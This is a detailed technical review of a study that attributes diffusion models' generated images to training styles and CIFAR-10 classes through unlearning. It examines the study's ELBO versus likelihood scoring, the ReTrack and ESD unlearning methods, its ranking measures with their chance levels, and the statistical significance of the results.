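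Ranking still makes sense because the sizes of the scores are hard to compare between images, and averaging them over 320 images would let a few images with large scores dominate the result. But publishing the top-ranked style's score and its lead over the runner-up alongside each ranking would let readers set aside the images for which the order means little. Deciding how large a lead must be for the order to be meaningful would require some idea of how much the scores vary when the same models are trained again.

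### Checking the ELBO against likelihood

The removal score stands in for a difference in log-probability, and the two can diverge. From the relation between the ELBO and the log-probability, it follows that

difference in log-probability = removal score + (full model's gap − retrained model's gap)

The ELBO would give exactly the right order if every model had the same gap for a given image, but unequal gaps can change the order. In the four-style example, suppose the gap is 30 for the full model and for the model without Dadaism, but 60 for the model without Cubism. The log-probabilities are then −970, −982 and −980. Removing Dadaism lowers the log-probability by 12 and removing Cubism lowers it by 10, so Dadaism now comes first.

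Unequal gaps are quite possible. Karczewski and colleagues show that the gap grows with the mismatch between the network's estimates and the distribution it generates. That mismatch might be larger for kinds of images the model has never trained on, which would affect the styles that matter most. They also found that different likelihood estimates for CIFAR-10 images agree almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.99 between two of them, but they measured this across images under a single model. Images differ so much in likelihood that almost any sensible estimate would put them in about the same order. The differences between models on one image are much smaller and harder to estimate accurately.

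Murata and colleagues tested this directly on CIFAR-10, using the full model, the ten retrained models and 2,048 generated images. They estimated log-probabilities with the probability-flow ODE, a deterministic version of the denoising process that lets one track how the probability density changes. The calculation uses random numbers, and their first attempt was unreliable because differences in those numbers and in how they batched the images changed the sign of some scores. They then gave every model the same images, batches and random seeds, and averaged over five seeds.

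The ELBO and likelihood scores are two reasonable ways of scoring the same retrained models. Their Pearson correlation, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was 0.820, and their Spearman correlation, which compares only their order, was 0.735. The two scores agreed on the most influential class for 68.3% of the 2,048 images and disagreed for the remaining 650 or so.

Most of these disagreements were probably near misses. The two rankings scored 0.939 out of 1 on NDCG@3, a measure that gives partial credit when the right classes appear near the top in the wrong order. A value that high would be very unlikely unless the top class under one score usually came second or third under the other.

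The disagreement also doesn't show that the ELBO was wrong each time. The ODE calculation gives the likelihood for deterministic sampling, but Murata and colleagues generated the CIFAR-10 images with a sampler that adds randomness at every step. Karczewski and colleagues explain that the two kinds of sampling define different distributions unless the network is perfect. For these images, the ELBO bounds the right quantity while the ODE numerically estimates a slightly different one, so neither is clearly the true score.

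The choice of score also affects how the attribution methods compare. Murata and colleagues evaluated each method against both rankings. The table includes their unlearned models, the single-image methods DAS and D-TRAK, and a similarity baseline that ranks classes by how closely their images resemble the query image.

| Method | Same top class, ELBO | Same top class, likelihood | Spearman, ELBO | Spearman, likelihood |
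|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned models | 72.7% | 64.5% | 0.265 | 0.187 |
| DAS | 71.6% | 63.9% | 0.267 | 0.236 |
| Similarity baseline | 66.2% | 58.8% | 0.246 | 0.204 |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 56.6% | 0.258 | 0.260 |

The unlearned models identify the top class most often under both scores, but their small lead over DAS shrinks to about a dozen images under the likelihood score. Over the whole ranking, the likelihood score moves them from nearly level with DAS to last of these four methods, and D-TRAK comes first. Murata and colleagues conclude that the ELBO is largely sufficient for finding the main contributor but may be coarser for lower-ranked groups, which seems fair.

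When the gold ranking uses likelihood instead of the ELBO, the unlearned models lose 8.2 percentage points on the top class and the similarity baseline loses 7.4. Murata and colleagues score the unlearned models with the ELBO too, but the baseline doesn't use it. If that overlap were the main reason the unlearned models do better under the ELBO ranking, they should have lost much more than the baseline. The likelihood ranking appears to be harder for most methods to match, perhaps because the estimates behind it are noisier.

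The 68.3% figure is what the retrained models achieve when scored with the ELBO and judged by likelihood. The unlearned models, scored and judged in the same way, reach 64.5%. Replacing retraining with unlearning therefore lowers the score for naming the top class by less than 4 points, a smaller drop than one might expect from the 27.3% disagreement with the ELBO ranking. The loss is much greater further down the ranking. On NDCG@3, the retrained models score 0.939 and the unlearned models 0.618.

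These results cover only CIFAR-10 classes. Murata and colleagues did not repeat the check for styles, where the two scores may well disagree more often. Several of the 16 styles share descriptors and some images mix styles, so the leading scores are probably closer together than they are for classes as different as cars and horses.

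## How an unlearned model produces the ranking under test

To get a ranking from unlearning, Murata and colleagues repeat the scoring with one change. They keep the full model, the query images, the prompts, the time steps and the noise, but replace each retrained model with an unlearned one:

unlearned score(k) = ELBO(x₀ | c; full model) − ELBO(x₀ | c; model that has unlearned k)

The full model's ELBO appears in both kinds of score, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

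retrained score(k) − unlearned score(k) = ELBO(x₀ | c; unlearned model) − ELBO(x₀ | c; retrained model)

Any disagreement about a style beyond the chance variation between training runs therefore reflects a failure to imitate retraining. Some failures don't affect the ranking, however. If an unlearning method always did half as much damage as retraining, all its scores would be wrong but the ranking would be the same.

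The invented example with four styles shows how errors do and don't matter:

| Style | ELBO, retrained | Score, retrained | ELBO, unlearned | Score, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubism | −1040 | 40 | −1018 | 18 |
| Dadaism | −1012 | 12 | −1009 | 9 |
| Crayon | −1001 | 1 | −1011 | 11 |
| Bricks | −998 | −2 | −999 | −1 |

The unlearned models give the order Cubism, Crayon, Dadaism, Bricks, whereas the gold ranking has Dadaism second and Crayon third. The largest error is for Cubism, whose score is 22 too low, perhaps because the model hasn't fully forgotten the style, but Cubism still ranks first. The smaller error for Crayon, whose score is 10 too high, puts it ahead of Dadaism. Unlearning Crayon may also have damaged something the model learned from other styles that contributes to the image.

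Unlearning methods have to avoid both kinds of error, so they usually minimize a sum of two losses. A forget loss changes the model's behavior on the forget set, and a preservation loss prevents its behavior on the retain set from deteriorating.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning forgets slowly

The obvious way to unlearn a group is to continue training the full model on the retain set alone. This uses the same loss as retraining, so with enough training it should produce a similar model. But it takes a long time, and *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Every training example is a noisy version of a retained picture, so the network gets almost no training on noisy versions of the forgotten pictures, and its outputs for them hardly change.

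They demonstrated this on a generator of handwritten digits whose training data was 1% T-shirts. Before unlearning, 0.83% of its pictures were T-shirts. After 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on the digits, 0.36% still were. On a generator of faces, 40 steps of fine-tuning did not visibly change how closely it could reconstruct a photograph it was supposed to forget.

Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set directly. It removed every T-shirt but also ruined the digits. The FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, rose from 1.17 to 277. ReTrack, the method Shi and colleagues propose, also removed every T-shirt, with an FID of 2.09.

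### ReTrack: steering towards retained pictures

ReTrack adds noise to a forgotten picture and trains the network to denoise it into similar pictures from the retain set. Murata and colleagues use the method on CIFAR-10, where a noisy picture of a horse might turn into a deer or a dog.

The justification starts from what a network trained only on the retain set would do with a noisy picture xₜ. Let q(xₜ | r) be the probability density of getting xₜ by adding noise to the retained picture r. The noise is Gaussian, so this density falls off exponentially with squared distance:

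q(xₜ | r) ∝ exp( −‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ · r‖² / 2σₜ² )

If xₜ came from the retain set, the probability that it came from r in particular is

w(r | xₜ) = q(xₜ | r) / sum of q(xₜ | r′) over all retained pictures r′

In that case the noise in it must be (xₜ − √ᾱₜ · r) / σₜ. The network can't know which picture it was, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the weighted average over all of them:

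ε̄(xₜ) = sum over r of w(r | xₜ) · (xₜ − √ᾱₜ · r) / σₜ

Training on the retain set therefore amounts to pulling the network's estimate towards ε̄(xₜ):

retain loss = average over noisy retained pictures of ‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε̄(xₜ)‖² + constant

The constant doesn't depend on the network. The final step changes where the noisy pictures come from. Let p_ret and p_for be the densities of noisy pictures made from the retain set and the forget set. An average over one density equals an average over the other if each term is multiplied by the ratio of the two, a technique known as importance sampling:

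retain loss = average over noisy forgotten pictures of [ p_ret(xₜ) / p_for(xₜ) ] · ‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε̄(xₜ)‖² + constant

This is the same loss that retraining minimises, but the noisy pictures now come from the forget set. This is why Murata and colleagues consider ReTrack the natural choice for imitating retraining.

The loss they use and the original method both leave out the ratio. Shi and colleagues offer a proof that their loss equals the retain loss even without the ratio, but the proof uses the same symbol for p_ret in one step and p_for in another. Murata and colleagues give the corrected formula in an appendix and acknowledge that their loss differs from it.

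Dropping the ratio changes how much weight the loss gives each noisy picture, but the target is still ε̄(xₜ), so a sufficiently flexible network trained for long enough would learn the same estimates either way. The change in weighting also makes ReTrack fast. Retained pictures almost never land close to a forgotten picture, so the ratio there is nearly zero and the exact loss gives these cases almost no weight. The exact loss, which keeps the ratio, is provably equal to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so it pushes the network's parameters in the same direction on average and should forget about as slowly. That proof does not cover the faster version, which drops the ratio.

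A further shortcut is to compute ε̄(xₜ) from the forgotten picture's 10 nearest neighbours in the retain set instead of all 45,000 retained pictures. This loses little at moderate noise, because the closest pictures have nearly all the weight. At the noisiest steps, almost any picture could have produced xₜ, so ten neighbours are a poor substitute for the whole set. In practice, the number of neighbours seems not to matter much. With 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 neighbours, the unlearned models' top class matched the gold ranking's for 72.0% to 72.7% of the query images, though even 50 neighbours are only about 0.1% of the retain set.

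Murata and colleagues also restricted ReTrack training to time steps 2,000 to 3,900 out of 4,000, roughly the noisier half. The ELBO covers all the steps and gives the most weight to the least noisy ones. At those steps, unlearning therefore changes the network only indirectly, through parameters that all the steps share. They don't report trying other ranges, though doing so seems more promising than varying the number of neighbours.

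### The preservation loss and its bias

Shi and colleagues found that ReTrack needs a second loss to protect the rest of the model. Without one, the digit generator's FID rose from 2.09 to 14.22. For this second loss, they used the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which moves the model towards the same solution as retraining.

Murata and colleagues replaced it with a loss that holds the unlearned model close to the full model on retained pictures:

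preservation loss = average over the retain set of ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂_full(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Murata and colleagues adapted the idea from *Score Forgetting Distillation* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2024), which makes a generator produce some other class in place of the forgotten one while matching the original model on the remaining classes. They say this loss makes training more stable but introduces some bias.

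The bias arises because the full model learned from the forget set too. Training on horses probably taught it something about legs and grass that helps with deer, so a model retrained without horses would do slightly worse on deer. The preservation loss discourages this change, so it should push the removal score for horses towards zero on a generated image of a deer while leaving the score on an image of a horse mostly unchanged. The top class would often still rank first, but the order of the less influential classes would be less accurate.

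The results fit this pattern, as the unlearned models usually find the top class but have a Spearman correlation of only 0.265 with the gold ranking. However, DAS, the attribution method that adds up single-image scores, shows the same pattern without a preservation loss, so the bias can't be the whole explanation. Running ReTrack with its original second loss would show how much the bias matters, but Murata and colleagues don't report this comparison.

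### How much the settings matter

For CIFAR-10, Murata and colleagues varied the length of unlearning and the weight of the forget loss, and kept the weight of the preservation loss at 1.

| Setting varied | Value | Same top class as the gold ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs of unlearning | 10 | 61.0% |
| | 20 (chosen) | 72.7% |
| | 30 | 72.8% |
| | 40 | 72.3% |
| | 50 | 71.7% |
| Weight of the forget loss | 0.003 | 52.0% |
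| | 0.01 | 70.2% |
| | 0.03 (chosen) | 72.7% |

Too little forgetting clearly lowers agreement. Beyond 20 epochs, the differences are too small to mean much with 2,048 images. The chosen forget weight was the largest tested, so a larger one might have done better. The learning rate mattered less, with agreement staying between 69.9% and 72.9% across a thirtyfold range.

They judged all these settings by agreement with the gold ranking on the same 2,048 images they used for the main result. Someone who turns to unlearning because retraining takes too much compute has no gold ranking to tune against, and could easily settle on a forget weight of 0.003 and lose 20 points. Isonuma and Titov (2024) faced the same problem in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*. They chose their settings on one test dataset and kept them for all the others, which gives a fairer idea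 of how such a method would perform in practice.

### ESD: pushing away from a concept

Murata and colleagues compared ReTrack with ESD, a concept-erasing method from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. ESD needs no training pictures, only a description of the concept. It starts from the idea of making an image less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept c:

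new probability of x ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

Here η sets the strength of the erasure. In terms of noise estimates, this becomes a training target built from two predictions of a frozen copy of the original model, one with the prompt c and one with no prompt:

target = ε̂(xₜ, t) − η · [ ε̂(xₜ, c, t) − ε̂(xₜ, t) ]

The bracketed term is the change the prompt makes to the estimate, and ESD trains the model to make the opposite change in response to that prompt. With η = 1, asking for Van Gogh moves the picture as far from Van Gogh as it used to move towards him. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still uses ESD as a baseline, so ESD remains a reasonable comparison.

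A model that had never trained on Van Gogh would not have learned to avoid him, and would probably respond to his name much as it responds to an unfamiliar word. Gandikota and colleagues state that they want to erase a visual concept, not to simulate the removal of known training data. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated, which one would also not expect from retraining.

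ESD's target overshoots in principle, but a short run of fine-tuning may not reach it. Chen and colleagues compared several methods with a retrained model on CIFAR-10, scoring how reliably each model failed to produce the forgotten class when asked for it. The retrained model scored 98.5%, ESD 91.2% and their own method 99.6%. Their method is the best of the three by the usual standard of concept erasing, but it forgets slightly more than the retrained model it is meant to match.

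In Murata and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, models unlearned with ESD matched the gold ranking's top class for 61.9% of images, compared with 72.7% for ReTrack. Both methods used the same preservation loss and 20 epochs of training. Murata and colleagues conclude that a method closer to retraining gives better attribution. This is plausible, but they report only one group of settings for ESD, and changing ReTrack's settings can shift its result by more than the 10.8-point gap between the methods. With half the training, ReTrack does slightly worse than ESD.

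ESD is also awkward to test on CIFAR-10 because the generator takes no prompts. Murata and colleagues therefore needed an additional class-conditional model to provide the prediction that ESD pushes away from. They report no ESD result for the style models, which would have suited the method.

### Prompts for a style that no longer exists

ReTrack's derivation doesn't carry over to generators that take prompts. The retain loss averages over pairs of pictures and captions, so removing a style from the training data also removes its captions. Suppose a prompt describes a sea with "energetic" and "dynamic forms", two descriptors from Abstractionism. If no retained caption combines these words, the network's prediction for that prompt doesn't affect the retain loss, so the loss provides no target ε̄(xₜ) for it.

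The retrained model still produces a prediction when it receives the prompt, and the gold ranking depends on that prediction. The prediction comes from how the network generalises from the captions it has seen, and an unlearning method has to estimate what it would be.

Murata and colleagues make this guess with substitute prompts, which keep the object and exchange the style. A caption for a sea in the style of Abstractionism might get the descriptors of Artist Sketch instead: "grayscale", "sketchy" and "soft shading". The full model then provides the target:

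forget loss = average of ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, original prompt) − ε̂_full(xₜ, t, substitute prompt)‖²

In both terms, xₜ is a noisy picture from the forget set. The unlearned model learns to predict for an Abstractionism prompt what the full model predicts for a prompt naming some other style. Because that other style changes from step to step, the network can do no better than predict the average of the full model's predictions, which probably resembles a blend of styles more than any one of them.

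The substitute style is random, with a preference for styles whose descriptors resemble those of the forgotten one. Murata and colleagues measure resemblance with CLIP, a network that represents texts and images as points in a common space:

probability of style s = 0.9 · exp(2 · similarity(s)) / (sum of exp(2 · similarity) over retained styles) + 0.1 / (number of retained styles)

The preference is mild. A style with a similarity of 0.9 is less than twice as likely to be chosen as one with 0.6.

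They compared this scheme with two simpler ones on the 320 style images:

| Substitute prompt | Same top style | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Another style, similar ones preferred | 45.6% | 0.239 |
| Another style, all equally likely | 44.7% | 0.104 |
| Style descriptors deleted | 40.0% | 0.118 |

The first two schemes differ by only three images on the top style, which is negligible. Deleting the descriptors lowers the count by another 15. This suggests that a model without Abstractionism, when given Abstractionism's vocabulary, produces some other style rather than no style. That fits UnlearnCanvas, where nearly every training picture has a style and many descriptors apply to several styles.

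The preference for similar styles appears to help much more with the rest of the ranking. Judging by the Spearman correlations, its effect is larger than I would expect from such a mild preference.

 
Murata and colleagues report no repeated unlearning runs, so part of the gap may be chance.

Unlearning with substitute prompts imitates retraining less closely than ReTrack does. ReTrack builds its targets from retained pictures only, but substitute prompts take theirs from the full model, which trained on the forgotten style. When a noisy picture still shows its style clearly, the full model can use that style to denoise it well under almost any prompt, and the unlearned model learns to do the same. This probably makes the removal scores too small, especially at the least noisy steps.

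### What unlearning saves

Murata and colleagues unlearned all ten CIFAR-10 classes in 1 hour 7 minutes, about 185 times faster than retraining. Scoring the images took another 55 minutes with either unlearned or retrained models, so the whole procedure was about 100 times faster (2 hours against 208).

The saving on UnlearnCanvas was much smaller. Unlearning 16 styles took 7 hours 18 minutes, and the total fell from 46 hours to 9, a factor of about 5. Retraining a style model was already quick, and unlearning took 2,000 steps, a fifth as many as retraining. At 27 minutes per style, unlearning a thousand artists would take 19 days on one processor, compared with 16 weeks for retraining.

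These times exclude training the full model, which is fair for a company that already has its generator. Anyone starting from scratch would have to add roughly 20 hours on CIFAR-10, which reduces the saving there to about tenfold.

### Unlearning the generated image instead

The method of Wang and colleagues reverses the procedure by unlearning the query image. The influence of a training image z is then the increase in its loss:

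influence(z) = loss(z; model that has unlearned the query image) − loss(z; full model)

The reversal works because influence is roughly symmetrical for small changes. Take one small gradient-ascent step of size η on a training group g. To a first approximation, the loss on the query image rises by

η · ∇loss(query) · ∇loss(g)

A single unlearning step on the query image raises the group's loss by the same amount as a step on the group raises the query image's loss, because the dot product of the two gradients is the same in either order. Isonuma and Titov show that the two directions agree for a single step and diverge as the number of steps grows.

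They also tested both directions against retraining. They fine-tuned a language model on four small datasets, two of which taught the same task as the test questions, and retrained it without each dataset in turn. Unlearning the datasets and unlearning the test questions both ranked the two relevant datasets above the two irrelevant ones, as retraining did, but each direction swapped one neighbouring pair in the retraining ranking. A second collection of four datasets gave the same result. This is encouraging, but the test is easy because there are only four datasets and the relevant ones are obviously different from the irrelevant ones.

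For image generators, the unlearning step needs care. Wang and colleagues use the update

θ ← θ + (α / N) · F⁻¹ · ∇loss(query)

where α is the step size, N is the number of training images and F, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the training loss is to each weight. Dividing by F keeps the weights that matter most for other images nearly fixed. When they used plain gradient ascent instead, the training images it picked out were no more influential in leave-K-out tests than random ones.

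Wang and colleagues warn that scores for single images may miss interactions within groups. Murata and colleagues also ran the method for 100 steps per image in the style test, where it did poorly, and the symmetry argument is weak over so many steps.

Unlearning by group requires one run per group, after which each new query image takes about 18 seconds to score on UnlearnCanvas. The reverse method requires a run for every query image, followed by a pass over the training images. In Murata and colleagues' test, this took 29 minutes per query image, even with only 20 pictures from each style, so unlearning by group took less total time after about ten query images.

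Computing the losses over the training data usually takes much longer than unlearning. On MSCOCO, Wang and colleagues needed 2 minutes to unlearn an image and 20 hours to compute the training losses. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, applied the method to a generator trained on 115,000 pieces of music. Unlearning one piece took 20 minutes, and computing the losses took about 5 hours on eight H100s.

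Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) avoid this pass at query time in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. They ran an improved version of the reverse method on 5,000 generated images and trained an embedding to predict its rankings. A similarity search can then find the influential images in a few seconds. Because the embedding is trained on the slower method's rankings rather than on results from retrained models, it is likely to reproduce that method's errors.

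## Comparing the two rankings: measures, chance levels and results

Each query image has two rankings of the same styles, one from the retrained models and one from the unlearned models. Murata and colleagues compare them with six measures of agreement and average each measure over the query images. They apply the same measures to the other attribution methods, whose scores for each style also give a ranking.

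### Six measures of agreement

Top-1 agreement is the share of images for which the method and the gold ranking put the same style first. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit when the method places the gold ranking's top style lower. For each image, the reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the place the method gives that style, so second place scores 1/2 and last place among 16 scores 1/16. The MRR is the average of these scores over the images. Top-3 overlap is the share of the gold ranking's first three styles that also appear in the method's first three, in any order.

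In the invented example with four styles, the gold ranking was Cubism, Dadaism, Crayon, Bricks, and the unlearned models gave Cubism, Crayon, Dadaism, Bricks. All three measures give this a perfect score of 1 because Cubism comes first in both rankings and Dadaism and Crayon swap places within the top three.

Spearman correlation does register the swap. If d is the difference between a style's places in the two rankings, and N is the number of styles, then

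Spearman = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (N · (N² − 1))

Dadaism and Crayon are each one place off, so the correlation is 1 − 6 · 2 / (4 · 15) = 0.8. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Every place counts equally, so if the unlearned models had swapped Cubism and Dadaism instead, the correlation would still be 0.8, but top-1 agreement would fall from 1 to 0.

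The other two measures cover more than the top style but give it extra weight. NDCG@3 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) comes from research on search engines. Each style gets a relevance, rel, which is N for the gold ranking's top style, N − 1 for the second, and so on down to 1. The measure then adds up the gains of the method's first three styles, with smaller weights for second and third place:

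DCG@3 = (2^rel₁ − 1) / log₂2 + (2^rel₂ − 1) / log₂3 + (2^rel₃ − 1) / log₂4

Here rel₁ is the relevance of the style the method puts first. Dividing by the gold ranking's own DCG@3 gives NDCG@3. In the example, the gains are 15, 7, 3 and 1. DCG@3 is 15 + 7/1.585 + 3/2 = 20.92 for the gold order and 15 + 3/1.585 + 7/2 = 20.39 for the unlearned models' order, so NDCG@3 is 0.975. Because the gain roughly doubles with each step up the gold ranking, the score depends mostly on where the method places the top gold style. With 16 styles, putting that style first gives 69% of the maximum score alone.

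Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the two rankings at every depth. Let X_d be the share of styles that the first d places of both rankings have in common. Then

RBO = (1 − p) · (X₁ + p·X₂ + p²·X₃ + … + p^(N−1)·X_N)

with p = 0.9. As *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) explains, the inventors of RBO wanted a measure for rankings of no fixed length, such as search results, in which the top places matter more. In the example the overlaps are 1, 1/2, 1 and 1, and RBO is 0.299.

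Even identical rankings of four styles would score only 0.344, which is why these two nearly identical rankings score so low. The weights add up to 1 only if the sum is infinite. When it stops after N terms, the maximum score is 1 − p^N, as *Don't Measure Once* (2026) points out for its own truncated version. The maximum is 0.815 for 16 styles, which Murata and colleagues also state, and 0.651 for 10 classes.

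### What a random ranking would score

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would achieve. Murata and colleagues give only one chance level, 10% for top-1 agreement on CIFAR-10. The other chance levels below were calculated for this report from the definitions, assuming a method that puts the N groups in a random order for each image.

Such a method puts the gold ranking's top group in each place with probability 1/N. Its expected top-1 agreement is therefore 1/N, and its expected reciprocal rank is the average of 1, 1/2, …, 1/N. Each of the gold ranking's first three groups has a 3/N chance of landing in the method's first three, so the expected overlap is 3/N. By the same argument X_d averages d/N, which gives

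chance RBO = ((1 − p) / N) · (1 + 2p + 3p² + … + N·p^(N−1))

For NDCG@3, every place in a random ranking has the same expected gain, so

chance NDCG@3 = average gain · (1 + 1/log₂3 + 1/2) / DCG@3 of the gold ranking

| Measure | Chance, 16 styles | Chance, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 0.0625 | 0.100 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.211 | 0.293 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.1875 | 0.300 |
| NDCG@3, formula as printed | 0.185 | 0.295 |
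| RBO | 0.324 (maximum 0.815) | 0.303 (maximum 0.651) |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0 |

RBO has the narrowest usable range. On the classes, random guessing scores 0.303 and a perfect ranking scores 0.651, so a difference of 0.01 between two methods is about 3% of the usable range, compared with 1% on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Results for the styles

The two rivals in this test are the similarity baseline, which uses CLIP embeddings, and the single-image method of Wang and colleagues.

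| Method | Top-1 | MRR | Top-3 | NDCG@3 | RBO | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned models | 45.6% | 0.582 | 0.405 | 0.734 | 0.446 | 0.239 |
| Similarity baseline | 33.8% | 0.467 | 0.291 | 0.672 | 0.393 | 0.117 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.7% | 0.214 | 0.249 | 0.588 | 0.355 | 0.147 |
| Random order | 6.25% | 0.211 | 0.1875 | see below | 0.324 | 0 |

The unlearned models do best on every measure. Their top style matches the gold ranking's for 146 of the 320 images, compared with 108 for the similarity baseline and 15 for Wang and colleagues' method. A random ranking would match for about 20. Unlearning does far better than chance, but its top style still differs from retraining's for more than half of the images.

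When unlearning doesn't rank the gold ranking's top style first, it usually places that style below second, though it still does better than a random ranking would. The unlearned models have a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.582, and the 146 images where they rank the right style first contribute 0.456 of that. The other 174 images contribute 0.126, so their average reciprocal rank is 0.23. That average would be close to 0.5 if the right style had usually come second in those cases, while a random ranking that missed the top style would average 0.16. Murata and colleagues suggest reading an MRR of 0.5 as meaning that the top style typically comes second, but this can mislead, because a method that puts it first half the time and near the bottom otherwise would also score a little over 0.5.

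Wang and colleagues' method is no better than chance at finding the top style, but its top-3 overlap and Spearman correlation are clearly above chance. It evidently captures some information about the second and third styles but not the first. One possible reason is that some styles rank fairly high for nearly every image, so a method can score above zero by favouring those styles regardless of the image.

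### The NDCG@3 values for the styles

The printed formula can't have produced the NDCG@3 column in the table above. The clearest case is Wang and colleagues' method. It scores 0.588, where guessing would score 0.185, even though it finds the top style no more often than guessing does.

A value this high is inconsistent with its other results. A top-3 overlap of 0.249 means that its first three styles shared, on average, only 0.75 styles with the gold ranking's first three. For an image with no shared style, the formula gives at most 0.125. With one, it gives at most 0.55, or 0.77 if that style is first in both rankings, which happened for 4.7% of the images. If the matches were spread over the images in the most favourable way, the average would be 0.45. By the same reasoning, the similarity baseline can score at most 0.57, against a reported 0.672, and the unlearned models at most 0.71,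 against a reported 0.734.

A common variant of NDCG uses the relevance as the gain. The top style of 16 then has a gain of 16 and the second a gain of 15, instead of 65,535 and 32,767. With this linear gain, a random ranking scores 0.558, and 0.588 is about what a method slightly better than chance would score.

The CIFAR-10 results fit the printed formula instead. TRAK, an older method for scoring single images, does little better than chance on every other measure. Its NDCG@3 of 0.317 is also just above chance with the printed formula (0.295), but would be well below chance with a linear gain (0.596).

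It therefore seems likely that the two tables use different gains, but this is an inference from the numbers, and some other error in the styles column could look similar. Murata and colleagues have released their code, and the evaluation scripts should settle the matter. The release keeps the two experiments in separate directories, so two definitions could easily have ended up in use. (The code may not match the published run in every detail. Its instructions say to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the 16 target styles, whereas the paper describes a full model trained on all 60.)

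The unlearned models score higher on the styles (0.734) than on the classes (0.677). If the styles column uses a linear gain, however, they do better on the classes relative to chance, covering 54% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with 40% on the styles.

The chance level also affects Murata and colleagues' conclusion that the similarity baseline is competitive on NDCG@3. On the styles, the baseline reaches 92% of the unlearned models' score, but with a linear gain, guessing would produce most of both scores. The baseline scores 0.114 above chance, about two thirds of the unlearned models' 0.176.

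### Results for the CIFAR-10 classes

On the classes, Murata and colleagues compare two unlearning methods, ReTrack and ESD, with the similarity baseline and three methods that compute influence from the network's gradients: DAS, D-TRAK and TRAK.

| Method | Top-1 | MRR | Top-3 | NDCG@3 | RBO | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned models (ReTrack) | 72.7% | 0.798 | 0.475 | 0.677 | 0.423 | 0.265 |
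| DAS | 71.6% | 0.794 | 0.473 | 0.675 | 0.422 | 0.267 |
| Similarity baseline | 66.2% | 0.755 | 0.462 | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.246 |
| Unlearned models (ESD) | 61.9% | 0.732 | 0.457 | 0.634 | 0.406 | 0.241 |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 0.731 | 0.466 | 0.639 | 0.409 | 0.258 |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0.309 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 10.0% | 0.293 | 0.300 | 0.295 | 0.303 | 0 |

Murata and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods struggle and that their unlearning method consistently outperforms them on measures of the top groups. This is true of D-TRAK and TRAK, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for DAS. DAS is within 0.004 of unlearning on every measure except top-1 agreement, where it is 1.1 points behind, and it is slightly ahead on Spearman correlation.

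DAS can do slightly better than the unlearned models over the whole ranking. When Murata and colleagues averaged only the ten highest scores in each class instead of all of them, the Spearman correlation rose to 0.278 and the top-3 overlap to 0.480, both higher than for the unlearned models, but top-1 agreement fell to 69.3%.

Speed is the stronger argument for unlearning. DAS took 35 hours 24 minutes for all 2,048 images, compared with about 2 hours for unlearning. DAS is also sensitive to its settings. It found the top class for only 29.3% of the images when its regularisation, which stabilises the influence estimates, was ten times as strong. However, the unlearned models also need careful tuning.

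The similarity baseline is much faster than either, at about a minute. It comes within 6.5 points of unlearning on the top class, which suggests that comparing images gives most of the answer for groups as distinct as cars and horses. For styles the gap is 11.9 points, so unlearning may be more useful where groups are harder to tell apart by eye. That comparison depends on the embedding. CLIP was trained to match images to captions, which mostly describe subjects, so an embedding trained to recognise styles might well close some of the gap.

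### Sampling error over the query images

Another set of generated images would have given somewhat different percentages. If a method finds the top group for a share s of n independent images, the standard error of s is

standard error = √( s · (1 − s) / n )

and an interval of about two standard errors either way should cover the true share 95% of the time.

| Method | Images | Top-1 agreement | Approximate 95% interval |
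|---|---|---|---|
| Styles: unlearned models | 320 | 45.6% | 40.2% to 51.1% |
| Styles: similarity baseline | 320 | 33.8% | 28.6% to 38.9% |
| Styles: Wang and colleagues | 320 | 4.7% | 2.4% to 7.0% |
| Classes: unlearned models (ReTrack) | 2,048 | 72.7% | 70.8% to 74.6% |
| Classes: DAS | 2,048 | 71.6% | 69.6% to 73.6% |
| Classes: similarity baseline | 2,048 | 66.2% | 64.2% to 68.2% |

Comparing two methods image by image is better than comparing these intervals, because both methods ranked the same images. Some images are probably easier than others for every method, and an image-by-image comparison cancels that shared variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the point that a paired comparison on the same questions is more powerful than a comparison of averages.

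A paired comparison depends only on the images that exactly one method gets right. Murata and colleagues don't report how many there were, but the totals limit the possible number. On the styles, unlearning was right for 146 images and the similarity baseline for 108. Even if the two were never right about the same image, the lead of 38 would be 2.4 standard errors (38/√254). Any overlap would make the lead more convincing. On the classes, unlearning leads the similarity baseline by about 133 images, which is at least 3.7 standard errors. Its leads over ESD and D-TRAK are larger.

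Unlearning's lead over DAS is about 22 images out of 2,048. It would be statistically significant only if exactly one of the two methods was right on fewer than about 126 images, or 6% of the total. The actual number is probably higher, because the methods work very differently and each is often wrong. Unlearning also stays slightly ahead when the gold ranking uses likelihood instead of the ELBO, and when 5% of the pictures are in the wrong group (67.3% against 66.6%). But all of these comparisons use the same 2,048 images, so they are not independent confirmations, and the results are best read as a tie.

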